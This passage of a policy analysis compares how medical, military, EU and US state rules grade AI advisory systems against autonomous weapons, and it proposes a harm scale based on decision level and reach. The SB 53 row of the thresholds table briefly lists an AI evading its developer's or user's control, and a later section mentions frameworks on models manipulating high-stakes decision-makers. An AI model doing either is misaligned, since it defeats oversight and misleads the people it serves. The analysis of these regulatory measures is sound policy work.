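European medical law already grades advice by the decision it informs. Under Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to the highest class if those decisions could cause death. A nurse's involvement would not lower the dose recommendation's class. American law is more lenient toward advice. Software that makes recommendations to clinicians can escape regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the clinicians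 can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The law requires only the opportunity for review, and physicians in experiments often accepted wrong advice they could have rejected.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles are exempt from this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, though they must still meet the directive's rules on testing and design.

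The directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". A drone with a new target-selection algorithm may therefore need two rounds of approval, while software that recommends 1,000 targets in a day needs neither. This omission doesn't mean that target advice was judged safer. The directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements, and other rules, including the law of war, cover targeting. But following the directive would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because the missile hit its intended target.

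The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

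The same memorandum affected advice more directly, because it rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning to readers. It also required extra safeguards where AI output was a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to national security. Of all the American rules, these came closest to ranking systems by position. The new memorandum calls for a replacement policy, consistent where appropriate with the government's guidance on civilian AI. The civilian guidance also uses a "principal basis" test, so officials could restore much of the earlier approach.

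Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, and the military would keep logs of the system's reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they already review weapons.

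These changes would close much of the gap for target lists. The logs might help investigators work out whether a recommendation changed a decision, which is still unclear for Minab. But repeated review would help only if the reviewers had newer or independent information. The proposal is also written for engagements, so it would not cover a forecast that persuaded a president to start a war. Such a forecast would contribute to thousands of engagements without being an AI recommendation for any of them.

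*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a broader approach in Congress. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June covers both autonomous weapons and military AI. It would require records of the data and logic behind target selection and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong safeguards in the final act.

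The repository of incidents, including near misses, may be the most useful part of the Senate draft for comparing advisory systems with weapons. If it covered decision support, it could record wrong recommendations that people rejected as well as those they followed. That would begin to provide a count of harmless errors, which histories of famous failures lack. Liang also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for its operational testing office, which would have to check the systems.

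### The blind spot in international talks

Negotiators in Geneva are working towards a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Their working text describes these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Advisory systems fall outside this description, even when their advice leads to deaths, because a person has to act on it.

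Erskine and Miller call the lack of attention to AI in decisions to start wars a regulatory "blind spot". They attribute it first to diplomats' focus on how countries fight wars, which leaves out both automated defences and AI advisers that could help to start one. Advisers are especially easy to overlook because they don't resemble weapons and often run on the same models that civilians use. Governments also keep their deliberations about war secret and are reluctant to accept limits on how they decide. Finally, regulators may suffer from a "failure of imagination" because nobody has yet shown that AI advice started a war.

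The absence of a treaty on AI advice is weak evidence that states consider it safe. Secrecy and sovereignty would hinder such a treaty even if every diplomat believed that advice was more dangerous than weapons. Inspectors can at least examine a captured drone, but few governments would let them read a cabinet briefing.

Erskine and Miller may also exaggerate the blind spot. They describe the US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI, which 51 states had signed by that November, as covering military AI only in the form of weapons. But the State Department has said that it also covers decision-support systems for defence leaders "from the battlefield to the boardroom". Under the declaration, states should also train people who use military AI to mitigate automation bias. But the declaration is not binding and does not mention decisions to go to war, so their main criticism still stands.

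More recent documents do cover advice, but only in general terms. In September 2024, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. As Erskine and Miller point out, it recognises that AI could change command and intelligence work, and lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. It also refers to the UN Charter, which governs when states may use force, as well as to the law on how they fight. A war begun on bad AI advice would clearly be one of the dangers it describes, but a government that started one would not have broken any duty in the document. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not.

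The UN General Assembly opened a separate track in December 2024 with Resolution 79/239, which asked for views on military AI, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General published a report on the responses in June 2025, and a follow-up resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These exchanges are the natural place to discuss war warnings and target lists, but states have given them no mandate to negotiate rules. The talks on autonomous weapons now at least have a target date.

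### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict how a military uses their models, and Anthropic's attempt led to the most public dispute over military AI in 2026. On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

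Courts have disagreed about the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

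Anthropic did not object to advising the military. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude. His main argument about weapons was that today's AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. The same unreliability would affect intelligence summaries, so the distinction between advising and attacking depends on people catching the mistakes. Two days after the statement, American forces struck the school in Minab, although people had reviewed the target.

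Anthropic's limit on weapons follows the ranking by lethality, but its limit on surveillance does not. Software that combines scattered records into a profile of every citizen injures nobody directly, and it is dangerous largely because it covers so many people. The company therefore recognised that information alone can do great harm, at least when a government uses it against its own population.

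A company has practical reasons to draw the line where Anthropic did. It can write "no fully autonomous weapons" into a contract and have some hope of recognising a violation. A ban on "bad advice about war" would be meaningless, and a ban on all advice about war would rule out uses that might prevent a war. But a company could set narrower conditions, such as barring the military from removing source information from intelligence summaries. The June memorandum makes such conditions harder to enforce. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

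### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore excludes both autonomous weapons and a defence ministry's model for warning of war. This exclusion doesn't rank advice below weapons, but it leaves the largest possible harms from advice to national governments.

In civil matters, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits, whether the software decides or only helps an official decide. The Act also requires that human overseers be able to recognise the danger of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone these high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

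A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption is reasonable for software that translates an application form, but riskier for software that summarises a claimant's file, because a summary can leave out a document that would have changed the official's mind. The software's supplier makes the initial assessment and has a financial interest in finding that the software has little influence.

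The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, so the Dutch model that scored childcare-benefit applications would have counted as high-risk. A rule aimed at harmful decisions would also have covered Robodebt, but the Act probably would not have. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, as Robodebt's averaging did.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

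Laws and company policies for the most capable AI models set thresholds for harm in deaths and monetary damage, and they count only harm to which the AI contributed in certain ways.

| Text | Amount of harm | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control |
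| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Contribute to the creation or use of such a weapon, or act without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Reach a dangerous level of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |

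The war in the illustrative comparison, with 100,000 deaths, would exceed every threshold in the middle column, but it would not count because a model that gives a government a wrong forecast does none of the things in the right-hand column. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

All three texts cover help with making a biological weapon, even though instructions do no harm until a person follows them. Someone who asks for such instructions will presumably use them, so the lawmakers don't treat the advice as less serious because a person has to act on it. This covers correct advice to people with bad intentions, but the texts leave out wrong advice to ordinary users.

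The RAISE Act's 2025 version came close to a general test for harm through advice. When another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted as the cause only if they were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer had reasonable ways to prevent it. The first condition resembles counterfactual influence, and the second resembles uptake. But the test applied only to harms in the Act's two narrow groups. Amendments in early 2026 brought the law close to California's, effective January 2027.

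Some companies' frameworks have a category for manipulation, which is the closest they come to covering advice. Google DeepMind added one in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, in 2023, but dropped it from the 2025 version and left the subject to other policies. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation, and mentions the targeting of "high-stakes decision-makers".

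That phrase fits well with a minister reading a briefing, but the category would cover only a briefing meant to mislead. A false alarm caused by a bad satellite image isn't manipulation. Developers can defend this exclusion by saying that they can test in advance whether a model helps with bioweapons, but not whether it will misjudge a future crisis. Still, they could test more than they do. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues already measures how often models recommend nuclear threats and how much their answers vary, and a company could set a limit on either before selling a model for strategic advice.

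### Risk catalogues and incident databases

The MIT AI Risk Repository, first released in 2024, collects risks from many earlier lists and classifies their causes by entity (human, AI or other), intent and timing. The first version listed AI as the cause of 51% of the risks and humans as the cause of 34%. Classifying by entity works badly for advice, because a wrong recommendation does harm only when an AI gives it and a human acts on it. A separate category for overreliance captures part of the problem. But the repository has no field for a system's level or reach, so overreliance on a homework helper and overreliance on a war-warning model would fall in the same category.

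The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident covers harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", so it includes both Minab and a war begun on bad advice. Events that could plausibly lead to harm count as hazards, which would include false warnings that leaders rejected. The OECD's 2022 scheme for classifying AI systems records how widely an organisation deploys a system and how much the system can do without a person, on a scale that starts with systems that only support human decisions. Neither document distinguishes advice to a clerk from advice to a head of government.

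CSET has developed a taxonomy to classify harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. The taxonomy records deaths and injuries, and whether a system acted independently, under supervision or through a human decision. It therefore includes the step between advice and harm that the MIT repository leaves out. But a harm counts only if it can be linked to an AI system's behaviour, and that link is easiest to establish when a machine hits someone. Comparing the number of advisory and acting incidents in the database would therefore mostly show which ones journalists had been able to trace.

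None of these catalogues is presented as a measure of how dangerous one kind of system is compared with another. They would be more useful for that purpose if they also recorded the highest level of decision the output informed and whether the human reviewers had independent information.

### Grading by level and reach first

A better scale could start with the damage a system's errors would do if nobody caught them, and lower the grade only if tests showed that reviewers did catch them. The table gives a rough trial of this scale on the illustrative systems. The initial score is the number of decisions a year multiplied by the deaths from one wrong decision. The adjusted score multiplies this by uptake, but only if someone has measured it. The trial assumes that tests have confirmed the target analysts' uptake of 0.6 and that nobody has measured the ministers' uptake.

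| System | Initial score | Adjusted score | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Target adviser | 5,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Strategic adviser | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200 |
| Automatic strategic responder | 200,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |

The new scale ranks the target adviser below the weapon and the strategic adviser above it, which matches their expected harm. MIL-STD-882E would not rank the strategic adviser above the weapon. But the new scale gives the strategic adviser the same score as the automatic responder, although the responder does 50 times as much harm. The military standard's control categories could break such ties by ranking the acting system higher.

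The scale also exaggerates the danger of strategic advice. The adviser's expected harm is four times the weapon's, but its score is 40 times as high. Even if tests confirmed that ministers followed only one wrong warning in five, the score would be 40,000, still eight times the weapon's. The main reason for the exaggeration is that the scale leaves out counterfactual influence, which is too uncertain to use. If that influence were as low as one in 100, the weapon would be the more harmful system, but the scale would still rank the adviser higher. A regulator might accept that for the sake of caution, but should not present the score as an estimate of harm.

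An advisory system could receive a lower grade if its reviewers caught planted errors. If they caught every one, 14 errors would be enough to show with 95% confidence that they accepted fewer than one wrong output in five, and 299 would be enough to show that they accepted fewer than one in 100. A targeting unit could work through 299 planted errors in exercises but a cabinet could not, although its intelligence staff might manage 14. Systems that advise on strategy would therefore tend to keep high grades simply because there is little evidence about their users.

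The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. In a realistic version of the Minab case, the reviewers would have the same outdated records as the software. They would probably approve the target, and the system would rightly get no discount. The caseworkers in Los Angeles rarely answered correctly after a wrong suggestion, so their review would have earned a very small discount.

A system's level depends on how people use it, which creates a problem for any scale that grades products. An army might buy a language model to summarise supply reports, and a year later an official might paste its summary into a briefing for the president. The software would be the same, but its grade should rise by several steps. The institution using the system would have to regrade it, and its officials would be tempted to describe every tool as a mere summariser.

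A high grade should also lead to different checks from those in the military standard. Index 1 requires analysing the code, but this reveals little about a language model whose behaviour comes mostly from its training. For an adviser, it would make more sense to check how old the underlying records are, whether readers can see the original sources, and whether anyone outside the system has confirmed the most important claim.
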